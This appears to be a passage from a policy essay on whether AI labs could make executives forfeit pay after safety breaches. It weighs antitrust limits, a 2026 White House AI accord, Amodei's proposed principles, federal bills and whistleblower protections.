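An agreement among labs that executives should lose some pay after a breach would be easier to defend than a cap on pay, but it would still set terms of employment. The labs could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge the plan. They could also lobby together for a statute, since antitrust law generally allows joint lobbying.

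### Pay in the accord and the bills of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers, none of which deals with pay: controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

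A pay rule would fit fairly easily into the accord. Labs could pay the internal team in cash, and the board committee could freeze an executive's deferred pay when it received a serious report. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They should get antitrust advice before discussing pay there. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing models. Even companies that keep their word may therefore end up with very different standards.

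Amodei's outline of 30 November doesn't propose rules on pay either. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and pacing development so that safety can keep up. The evaluators would have access similar to employees', so they could check whether a lab had cut the pay of someone who broke its rules.

The leading federal bills don't appear to regulate how labs pay their staff. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that OpenAI backs, would require labs to use outside evaluators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams. Such a pause would probably cut the value of equity at every lab at once, but no rival could lure staff away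 by continuing to train more capable models in the US.

The closest proposals concern retaliation against whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* compares the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with similar provisions in the yearly defence bill and the Great American AI Act. These proposals would bar companies from making staff agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration. A lab that wants an arbitrator to decide what happens to a whistleblower's equity should therefore let her choose to go to court instead.

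*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democratic leaders who take over Congress in January have joined calls for AI legislation, although the White House may resist it. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Under such a law, California could require forfeiture terms at labs even if Congress did not. A smaller first step would be to make labs publish which staff the terms cover, what those staff can lose and how often they have lost it. That would fit California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Amodei describes as transparency laws.
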